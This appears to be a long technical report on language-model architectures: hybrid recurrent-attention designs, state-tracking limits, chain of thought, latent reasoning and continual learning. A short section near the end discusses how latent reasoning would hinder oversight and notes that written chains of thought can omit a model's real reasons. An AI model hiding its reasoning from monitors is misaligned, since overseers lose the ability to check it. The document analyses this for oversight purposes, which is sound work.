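Layers of this kind can train in parallel because their updates only multiply the old state by one term and add another. An ordinary LSTM can't, because it applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step. If the state is a single number h, the steps h → a₁h + b₁ and h → a₂h + b₂ combine into h → a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form. A GPU can therefore combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, without first computing the states in between.

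### Mamba and other members of the family

Mamba layers have a different origin. They come from state space models, equations that describe how a system changes continuously in response to an input. The result is nevertheless very close to linear attention, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, explain. For one channel of the input, the second version, Mamba-2, uses the update

h ← αh + γBx,  output = Cᵀh

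B corresponds to the key, C to the query and x to the value. If α and γ are always 1, this is linear attention. Otherwise α, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token, shrinks the whole state before each write. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the variable in the example reads back as 0.5 × 3 + 5 = 6.5. An α near zero would bring the result close to 5, but it would also erase everything else in the state.

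Gated DeltaNet combines this decay with the delta rule:

S ← αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The layer can use α to fade the whole table and β to overwrite the value under one key. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives each dimension of the key its own decay, so it might keep 99% of one part of the table at each token and only half of another. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that a single β still controls how strongly the layer overwrites.

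Mamba-3 keeps Mamba-2's basic form but lets each update use the previous token's input as well as the current one. Its state can rotate as well as shrink, which helps with state tracking. One variant does up to four times as much arithmetic per generated token on a state of the same size. The delay is about the same, because a GPU already spends much of each step moving the state in and out of memory. At 1.5 billion parameters, this variant's average score on language benchmarks was 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer's and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet's. Without the extra arithmetic, Mamba-3 led Gated DeltaNet by 0.6 points.

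More flexible updates seem to help in hybrid models too. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) built hybrids from the same trained transformer with different recurrent layers. On long-context reasoning, Gated DeltaNet outperformed Mamba-2. Gated KalmaNet, which repeatedly solves for the table that best fits the keys and values so far, outperformed both. Merrill and colleagues also found that Gated DeltaNet outperformed Mamba-2 in models trained from scratch with up to a billion parameters.

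### Why a fixed-size state loses details

A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values, so it can't distinguish more than 2ᴮ different texts. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that a model's output can't contain more information about earlier tokens than the model still stores. Ordinary prose can be summarized well because much of it is redundant, but a list of random phone numbers has almost no redundancy, so a fixed-size state must lose some of the digits if the list is long enough.

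In practice, recall suffers well before the state is full, because keys interfere with each other unless they are at right angles. If each key has only two numbers, at most two keys can all be at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer using the delta rule has stored 3 under (1, 0) and 5 under (0, 1), and then writes 10 under (0.6, 0.8). It reads back the 10 correctly, but the 3 has turned into about 5.5 and the 5 into about 8.4. Keys in Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers have 96 numbers, so each head has room for at most 96 keys that don't interfere. A long text has many more tokens than that, and copying it exactly is especially hard because every token matters.

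Merrill and colleagues tested recall by training small models on short programs. Each program defined a list of random bits, and the model had to give the bit at one position, so guessing would be right about half the time. A transformer was nearly perfect at every length tested. A purely recurrent model with Gated DeltaNet layers got 83% right with 64 bits and 68% with 128. A hybrid of the two made no mistakes.

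Eight 16-bit numbers can hold 128 bits, so the recurrent model probably didn't run out of space. It seems to have failed to learn how to store the bits so that they stayed distinct. Better training or a better update rule might improve recall, up to the limit set by the size of the state.

Chen and colleagues measured how adding attention to a recurrent model affects exact retrieval. With a state of only 64 numbers, the recurrent model failed 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer of attention over the whole context reduced the error to zero. They note that the two models didn't have equal memory, because the attention layer's memory grows with the context. This extra memory makes exact retrieval possible.

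A few attention layers can be enough because each one adds the value it retrieves to the current token's vector, and the residual connections carry that value to every later layer. The recurrent layers can also prepare the lookup. For example, an induction head needs each token's vector to record which token came before it, and a recurrent layer can easily add that information.

The attention layers seem to do most of the retrieval in trained hybrids. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (Liu, He and Qiu, 2026) cites earlier work that reached this conclusion. Several hybrids, including Olmo Hybrid and Moonshot's Kimi K3, omit rotary position encoding from their attention layers. The recurrent layers already process tokens in order, so the attention layers can specialize in matching content.

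### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Olmo Hybrid is the most informative public test of this design, because the Allen Institute had already trained a very similar transformer, Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window layers, three-quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept attention over the whole context in the other quarter. They cut the heads from 32 to 30 to keep the models close in size. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion. Both trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens at about the same speed.

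The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and 35% fewer to reach the same loss on web text. After the first and longest stage of training, the hybrid was ahead in math and on multiple-choice questions but behind in code (17.1 against 19.6) and on questions with free-form answers (66.8 against 68.5). After further training on selected data and longer texts, it led in all five groups of tests, clearly on science questions (70.0 against 66.2) but barely in math (55.1 against 54.6).

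On RULER, the set of artificial long-context tasks, the hybrid did worse at 4K tokens and better at every greater length:

| Model and treatment of position encoding | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, rotary encoding adjusted | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, rotary encoding adjusted | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, rotary encoding removed | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

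Merrill and colleagues highlight a gain of 14.1 points at 64K, but they compare the last row with the first, so that figure includes the effect of removing the position encoding. When both models use the same method, the gain is 6.0 points.

The comparison also doesn't show that recurrent layers are better than full attention, because the recurrent layers replaced layers that could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Results from Chattopadhyay and colleagues support the narrower conclusion that recurrent layers are better than sliding-window attention. On long-context benchmarks, their hybrids with recurrent layers beat a hybrid with sliding windows by at least 5.5% in relative terms, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state.

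To find out whether the advantage depends on scale, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. If everything else were equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens to make the last term equally small. The full fit predicts a saving that grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion.

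The prediction for 70 billion parameters is a long extrapolation, and the uncertainty is large when the exponents are free to vary. At 10²² operations, the predicted loss is 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The 7-billion-parameter run is stronger evidence, although it compared only one pair of models.

The hybrid's worst results came after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Merrill and colleagues reused Olmo 3's recipe and data with few changes. The resulting assistant scored higher than Olmo 3's on MMLU, a test of knowledge (73.6 against 69.1), but much lower on the 2024 AIME, a math competition for high-school students (10.1 against 23.5). It also scored lower on another math test (72.9 against 79.6) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (57.3 against 69.3). In versions trained to reason at length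 before answering, the AIME gap was much smaller (66.2 against 69.6).

Merrill and colleagues suspect that the data suited Olmo 3 better. Rounding errors seem to have been a problem too, because a recurrent layer carries them from one token to the next. Scores dropped sharply unless the team either stored the state at higher precision or turned off a common software optimization, which made the hybrid slower. These look like problems that better tools could solve, but developers have to choose an architecture based on the tools they have now.

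A fixed-size state doesn't guarantee good results on texts longer than those in training, either. Liu and colleagues trained hybrids of up to 1 billion parameters on texts of 4K tokens. Up to that length, hybrids with linear attention did better than those with sliding windows, but they did worse on longer texts. After further training on texts of 32K tokens, the linear attention hybrids did better. Limiting the linear attention to a window also helped, and let one model find a hidden item in texts 16 times longer than any it had trained on.

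### Adoption by leading developers

Hybrids have spread quickly. Of the models that Tan and colleagues could classify, none of the 6 from 2022 and 2023 were hybrids, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from the first nine months of 2026. They also count models that combine different kinds of softmax attention as hybrids, so not all of these hybrids have recurrent layers.

Alibaba's Qwen models switched from attention in every layer to a mix of Gated DeltaNet and full attention with Qwen3-Next in 2025, and Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 kept this mix in 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano has 85% Mamba-2 layers and 15% attention layers. In tests by Merrill and colleagues, Nemotron 3 Nano scored 85.9 on RULER at 64K, slightly above Olmo Hybrid, despite having a smaller share of attention layers. But it was also trained on about four times as many tokens, so this doesn't show that its mix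 is better.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the largest example. Its model card lists 93 layers, of which 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use latent attention with an added gate. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 scored 74.7 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, compared with 73.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that K3 trailed both models overall.

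The report also lists a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency for K3 over its predecessor, K2. That figure combines the effects of several changes, including a new mixture of experts and better data, so it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

Recurrent layers also make a model harder to serve. According to Kimi (2026), Kimi Delta Attention complicates prefix caching, in which a server reuses earlier work when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. With a KV cache, the server can keep the entries for the matching part and drop the rest. A recurrent state mixes together all the tokens processed so far, so the server can't remove the last thousand tokens and has to restart from an earlier saved copy. This matters a lot for coding agents, which resend the same long history with each step. Moonshot charges $0.30 per million input tokens when it can reuse earlier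 work and $3.00 when it can't, and says it can reuse work for over 90% of input in coding. Moonshot wrote new software to make this possible for K3.

The 11 leading open-weight models in the list by Tan and colleagues come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as of September 22, 2026:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Total parameters (active) | Layers that pass information between tokens |
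|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | 1.02 trillion (42 billion) | 60 sliding-window, 10 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 552 billion (8–16 billion) | Compressed sparse attention with a sliding window |
| K2-Horizon | September | 375 billion (23 billion) | Full attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 320 billion (18 billion) | 34 Kimi Delta Attention, 11 sparse attention |
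| GLM-5.3 | August | 744 billion (40 billion) | Sparse latent attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | 176 billion (6 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet per sparse attention layer |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro 0813 | August | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Two kinds of compressed attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | August | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | 3 Gated DeltaNet per full attention layer |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August | 27 billion (all) | 3 Gated DeltaNet per full attention layer |
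| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 latent attention |
| MiniMax-M3 | June | 428 billion (23 billion) | 3 full attention, 57 sparse attention |

Five of the 11 models mix recurrent layers with attention, each with about three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The other six use only softmax attention. The list doesn't show which design is best, because the models also differ in size, data and post-training. The five hybrids also come from only three developers, and three of the five are Qwen models.

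### MiniMax's return to attention

MiniMax, another Chinese company, tried recurrent layers early and gave them up. Its first large hybrids combined softmax attention with Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without the delta rule. It went back to full attention in every layer for M2 in 2025. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, the M2 team said linear attention seemed fine on ordinary prompts but was less accurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

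Olmo Hybrid's low scores in competition math after post-training fit this complaint, but the weakness seems avoidable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned Qwen3-32B, a transformer, into a hybrid by replacing half its attention layers with recurrent ones. After both models had the same post-training, the hybrid came within about 1% of the original on reasoning benchmarks. K3 is also strong at reasoning, scoring 93.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions against 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax used an older kind of recurrent layer, and later ones may have fixed part of the problem.

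MiniMax later moved from full attention to sparse attention, which M3 (June 2026) uses in 57 of its 60 layers. The company still wanted to reduce the computation that long contexts need, but it chose a method that keeps an entry for each token.

### Extension or replacement

Most of K3's layers are recurrent. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 36 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 12 of full attention, the same split as in the hypothetical AGI Heron. A strict definition of the transformer would exclude both.

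Most of the rest of the design hasn't changed, however. The recurrent layers even compute queries, keys and values, or close equivalents.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues relied on this similarity to convert transformers into hybrids with little training. They replaced selected attention layers with recurrent layers that started from the old weights, and trained each new layer to imitate the one it replaced. Then they trained the whole model on next-token prediction. Converting Qwen3-8B took fewer than 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion it was originally trained on. A transformer's weights would be a much less useful starting point if the hybrid were a fundamentally different kind of model.

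All 11 of the leading open models use attention, and five of them also have recurrent layers. This also suggests that recurrence in current hybrids is an addition to attention rather than a replacement for it, though the attention layers could still become fewer as recurrent ones improve.

The ratio of about three to one shows that a leading open model doesn't need softmax attention in every layer, but it is weaker evidence that three to one is the best mix. Merrill and colleagues compared ratios at 1 billion parameters using bits per byte, a measure of loss where lower is better. The hybrid scored 0.674 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 0.669 with three and 0.675 with seven, while the transformer scored 0.682. The differences between the hybrids are small, and at 600 million parameters the hybrid with seven did best. Nemotron 3 Nano has between five and six Mamba-2 layers per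 attention layer. Developers may have settled on three partly because it worked for others and they could avoid a search that takes a lot of compute.

The best ratio may also depend on context length. Average loss is a poor measure of whether a model can find one line in a million tokens, a task that may need more attention layers. But the cache in those layers still grows with the text, so processing a million tokens takes a lot of memory and computation. This is probably why K3 uses latent attention in its remaining attention layers, and why GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use sparse attention in theirs.

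As with Heron, the ratio doesn't show how much each kind of layer contributes. A fair test would remove some recurrent layers from one copy of a large trained hybrid and the same number of attention layers from another, then compare their losses on different tasks, although a model trained with both kinds might do badly without either.

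## Fixed depth, state tracking and reasoning in steps

Besides saving memory, recurrent layers may have another advantage over attention. A recurrent network updates its state once per token, so a longer text gives it more steps that build on one another. A transformer has the same number of layers for every text, so a longer text adds parallel computation but no more successive steps. With 32 layers, a calculation in one pass can have about 32 successive steps, whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

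### Five cups

Suppose five identical cups stand in a row with a ball under the third, and a text lists the swaps: 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5. The ball moves from position 3 to 1 and then to 2, stays there during the third swap, and ends at 5. Each swap's effect on the ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. Attention can look up any swap in the list, but no single entry contains the answer. Researchers call such problems state tracking because the model has to keep an up-to-date record of a changing situation.

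Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use the swapping of five objects as their model case because many other tasks contain it. These tasks include following a chess game from a list of start and end squares, running a program that swaps variables, and reading a story in which people trade coins. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that any other state-tracking task in the same family can be converted into tracking five or more objects.

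Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is hard. With two cups, the model only has to compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and it can count them all at once. Three and four cups allow more complicated shortcuts, but nobody knows of a shortcut for five.

### The limit on fixed depth

The theory describes a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. These gates can take any number of inputs. They include majority gates, which let the circuit count by outputting 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to the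 logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe the reverse is false (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but this still seems to be unproved.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) showed that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass, if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. The five-cup problem is NC¹-complete, so a TC⁰ solution to it would give TC⁰ solutions to everything in NC¹. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no such transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of unlimited length, however well it is trained. The paper also suggests that the limit comes from parallelism itself. Developers chose architectures that can process all positions at once, and any equally parallel design will probably have similar limits.

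SETH was also a popular conjecture until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October, so the conjecture this result depends on could be false too. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version that needs no conjecture, but assumes that every number in the transformer has a fixed number of bits. This confines the transformer to AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates, and the five-cup problem is known to lie outside it. Fixed precision is a restrictive assumption, though. Merrill and colleagues point out that such a transformer can't even spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text. Small choices like this change the results a lot, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

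### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Real lists of swaps are finite, and a model can handle fairly long ones with few layers if it combines neighboring swaps first. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement of the cups, and so are two rearrangements in a row. Combining neighbors reduces 128 swaps to 64 rearrangements, then to 32, and to one after seven rounds. A transformer can do all the combinations within a round in parallel because they don't depend on each other, so the depth it needs for n swaps grows only as log n.

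In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log n times, where n is the input length, can recognize any regular language. A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Tracking five shuffled cups is such a problem, because the cups have only 120 possible arrangements. Logarithmic depth is also enough to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal calculated that 32 layers are enough for regular languages on inputs of up to 107 symbols, and that every four extra layers double that length, so 80 layers are enough for 440,000.

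These constructions are theoretical and assume idealized attention, and training might not find them. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) trained small transformers on a close relative of the five-cup problem, in which each token is one of the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. The training target was the correct arrangement at every position. In one pass, models with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements. Doubling the layers nearly quadrupled that number, but each model still lost track beyond some point.

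### State that moves out of reach

A transformer can run into trouble before it runs out of layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write state tracking in the general form

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ is the state after token t, xₜ is the token itself and f is the update rule. Each layer can use only what the layer below it produced for the current and earlier tokens. If the model works out the first arrangement of the cups in layer 5, the second can appear in layer 6 at the earliest and the third in layer 7. Layers 1 to 5 of all later tokens can't reach any of them. Combining updates in pairs avoids this, but only if the combined update is simple enough to represent and the model has learned the method.

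In their main example, a man called Fred takes the day off work, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. When a user asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals there, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if Fred were at a river. When the user then asked whether this bank was likely to have an ATM, the model answered that it was highly likely, without acknowledging the change of meaning.

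Mozer and colleagues explain this with an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. The vector at "bank" was a mixture of the two meanings in the early layers and came to represent the river bank only in later layers. The early layers at "ATM" could use only the mixture, and the words "bank" and "ATM" by themselves suggest money.

In another example, a user asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The Fast version answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers. The Thinking version chose 42 in its written reasoning and answered "lower" to 60, but then also answered "lower" to 42.

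The bank example fits the depth explanation better than the number game does. In the game, the Fast version could have worked out the allowed range by comparing the new guess with each earlier answer, which takes very little depth. The Thinking version only had to look up the number in its context. Both seem to have failed to use available information. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make the bank mistake much less often.

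They suggest two reasons why transformers do so well despite the problem. A transformer can go back over its whole input, so it can often retrieve information instead of tracking it. It can also store different parts of a situation separately, so that updating one person's location doesn't involve anyone else's.

### Writing the state down

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes as tokens before it answers. For the five cups, the model could write the arrangement after each swap. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so every layer of the next pass can use a result computed deep in the network. Writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes, and each pass can use the results of the earlier ones.

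How much this adds depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the following for inputs of length n, partly by assuming a small change to how the transformer normalizes its vectors:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and only problems that need no more than about log n bits of working memory |
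| In proportion to n | All regular languages, including the five cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, because it can write the output of one gate at each step. Both papers prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

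He and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any transformer, regardless of its training. If its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots, the transformer can be no more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit. The dots make the computation wider but not deeper. In their experiments, small models with a chain of thought tracked up to 128 rearrangements perfectly. With filler instead, they were right 1.5% to 1.9% of the time, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

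When the small models learned to write down only some of the arrangements in the chain, they did no better than guessing. They probably failed because the task is hard to learn, rather than because they lacked depth, since a four-layer model with a training target at every position could combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass.

Large language models also have trouble carrying out the steps. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same problem, described as a series of rotations of an object. With its full chain of thought, the model got 62% right for 4 rotations, 29% for 8, and at most 7.5% for longer series.

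Removing the chain of thought lowered four open models' scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME by 82 points. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed the scores by at most 4.5 points, but a shuffled chain still includes the sentence that states the answer, and the model can copy it. The experiment is good evidence that the models reached most of their answers while writing the chain, but it doesn't show that every sentence mattered.

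### The cost, the objection and the success of reasoning models

Tracking a million swaps this way takes at least a million written tokens. Each token needs a full pass through the model and takes up space in the context. Combining the swaps in pairs would take only 20 rounds. The theorem about P is even less practical, since Merrill and Sabharwal expect running a large model a polynomial number of times to be usually infeasible.

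Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. It makes sense to talk yourself through a calculus problem, but someone reading a novel doesn't have to keep restating how two characters are related. Writing such inferences down wastes computation and fills the model's context. They argue that a better model would carry this information forward in its internal state.

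In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) tested models on 12-second videos in which three identical cups or cards change places five times. Gemini 3 Pro found the right one 34% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Molmo2, an open model, exceeded 90% after Liu and Lee trained it to write out the objects' paths before answering. They attribute the failures partly to fixed depth, based on their proof that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is NC¹-complete.

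That proof doesn't cover three cups, and most of the models did much worse after even a single swap, which needs very little depth to track. Gemini's written reasoning was often logical but described swaps that never happened. The models seem to have misperceived the video, and writing out the paths may have helped mainly by making Molmo2 use its existing ability to follow objects.

The strongest evidence against the objection is what reasoning models have achieved. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settles how fast the work of multiplying two large matrices has to grow with their size. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than one of P ≠ NP. He doesn't describe how the AI reasons, but OpenAI trains its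 released models to reason before they answer, so chains of thought probably contributed.

Written reasoning may still be wasteful, but that hardly matters when a model is working on a famous open problem, even if it writes millions of tokens. It matters more for a robot that has to keep track of a room in real time, or an assistant that has to remember who knows what in a long conversation. Mozer and colleagues' objection is strongest for these tasks, where the model needs many small updates and has little time to write them down.

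### Looping, latent reasoning and recurrence

Researchers are working on three ways to give a model more sequential steps without making it write more tokens. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Latent reasoning feeds a vector back into the model as its next input without turning it into a token. Recurrence across tokens passes a state from each token to the next. The "no" entries in this table assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

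| Design | Can it track five cups over any number of swaps? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer, fixed number of loops | No | Parallel across tokens |
| Looped transformer, loops increase with log n | Yes | Parallel across tokens, but with more layers to compute |
| Latent reasoning, fixed number of steps | No | One latent step after another |
| Latent reasoning, steps increase in proportion to n | Yes | One latent step after another, and many more of them |
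| Mamba and similar layers with simple updates | No | Parallel across tokens |
| Gated DeltaNet with a stronger update | Yes, if the arithmetic is exact | Parallel across tokens |
| Full recurrence, as in older recurrent networks | Yes, and it can use arbitrary update rules | One token after another |

Looping is the easiest to add, because the repeated layers share parameters and all the tokens can still go through each loop together. In 2025 experiments, Merrill and Sabharwal found that depth proportional to log n was necessary and sufficient for training transformers to recognize hard regular languages. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes these experiments only as a sign that logarithmic depth might be necessary.

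Mozer and colleagues object that looping doesn't allow indefinite state tracking, because the state still moves to a later layer or loop with each update. This is compatible with the logarithmic result. Any number of swaps combines into one of 120 rearrangements, so a model can combine many swaps before applying them to the state. Other updates, such as the steps of an arbitrary computer program, may not combine into anything simple, in which case the model needs about one layer or loop per update.

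Latent reasoning keeps more information from one step to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits. But He and colleagues point out that a fixed number of latent steps has the same limit as a single pass, so no training method can make a few steps enough for a truly sequential task. Latent reasoning is also slower to train, because a model can process written reasoning in parallel but has to compute latent vectors one after another.

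The Tiny Recursive Model, the Sudoku solver from 2025, shows that latent reasoning can work well in a very small network. It is weak evidence about state tracking, however, because the Sudoku grid has a fixed size, so a fixed number of steps might be enough.

Whether recurrence across tokens lets a model track state depends on the type of update. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that Mamba and its relatives at the time were confined to TC⁰, as transformers are. In their experiments, an older type of recurrent network learned to track five objects with a single layer, while transformers and Mamba did not learn it with any fixed number of layers. Mamba can shrink each number in its state but can't move it to another position, which is necessary for tracking a swap.

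A small change to the delta rule makes swaps possible. Suppose the state for two cups is (1, 0), with the ball under the first. An ordinary Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, with β between 0 and 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, the state becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the ball's position is lost. With I − 2βkkᵀ instead, the state becomes (0, 1), which is a swap. The same method works for any two of five cups. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a state of n − 1 numbers is enough for n objects. Training can still run in parallel, as with the ordinary delta rule.

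In practice β only gets close to 1, so errors build up. At β = 0.99, a swap turns (1, 0) into (0.01, 0.99), and after 100 swaps the two numbers are about 0.57 and 0.43.

Olmo Hybrid uses this stronger update, unlike Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve some problems related to running code that neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet models can, and hybrids learned to solve them in experiments. This ability may not explain why Olmo Hybrid needed fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, because ordinary text and exam questions rarely involve such problems. The study offers a theoretical explanation of how the ability and the token savings could be connected.

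Only full recurrence can apply an arbitrary update to the state at every token of a sequence of any length, but it gives up the parallel training that helped transformers overtake recurrent networks. The ParaRNN method made LSTMs fast to train by preventing the entries of the state from influencing one another, but a layer needs that influence to move information between entries. Mozer and colleagues suggest pretraining an ordinary transformer in parallel and adding recurrence only in a later stage. They also suggest updating the state once per sentence instead of once per token.

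### What people can read

Moving reasoning out of text would make models harder to oversee. A person or a monitoring program can check a chain of thought for mistakes or signs of bad intent, but nobody can read a latent vector directly, and interpretability tools recover only part of its content. Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. He and colleagues cite earlier findings that chains of thought often leave out the real reasons for an answer. Their theorems imply that the text must contain intermediate results in some form when a sequential task is long enough, but they don't guarantee that the form is honest or that people can understand it. A model can also do any reasoning that fits into a single pass without writing it down. With their chains of thought erased, the four open models still solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500.

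## Memory and learning after training

A model's chain of thought and recurrent state normally last only for one task or conversation. Continual learning means learning from new experience after deployment and retaining what was learned, without losing old skills. Today's language models mostly don't learn this way, although people do in every job.

Suppose a company gives its accounts department an assistant built on a language model. Over six months, the assistant has to learn that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval, that the limit drops to $300 in April, and which suppliers tend to send the same invoice twice. It can keep this information in its context, in an external store such as a file of notes, or in its weights (the network's parameters).

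### Context, external stores and weights

The context is the easiest place to add new information. Through in-context learning, the assistant can follow a rule as soon as someone types it, and attention can look up the exact wording. But if the assistant reads and writes 50,000 tokens per working day, it would fill GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens in 21 days. Six months of work would come to more than 6 million tokens. Recall can weaken well before the window is full, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a new session starts with an empty context.

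An external store lasts as long as the company wants, and the staff can read, correct and delete its entries. A program usually searches it for entries similar to the current request and copies them into the context. The search can miss a relevant entry, such as a rule filed under "refunds" when a customer asks for a "credit note". If nobody deletes the old limit, the search may return both $500 and $300. The assistant also has to put what it learned into words, and a note that a supplier "often bills twice" leaves out much of what it could learn from checking a thousand of the supplier's invoices.

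Better memory outside the weights can still greatly improve a model's performance. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with the ARC Prize's harness (the program that runs the model), and 99.9% with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory. Forrester adds that what the model learns is lost when the run ends.

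Knowledge in the weights takes up no context and needs no search, and it can change how the model processes all its input. However, it is hard to inspect or delete, and adding to it can damage the knowledge already there.

The best place to store new learning depends on what has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods for teaching Qwen3-8B to use tools, then answer financial questions, then answer biology questions. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which changes the weights but penalizes outputs that differ from the previous model's, was the only method that ended at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

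The same penalty seems to make outdated facts harder to replace. A form of reinforcement learning adapted best to facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The accounts assistant would need to learn new procedures and also stop applying the $500 limit.

### Scores for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores ten abilities out of 10 points each, and gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Four of the points for this ability are for linking pieces of information, including applying a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three are for recalling things exactly after a delay. GPT-5's total score was 30 points higher than GPT-4's, with no gain in long-term memory storage.

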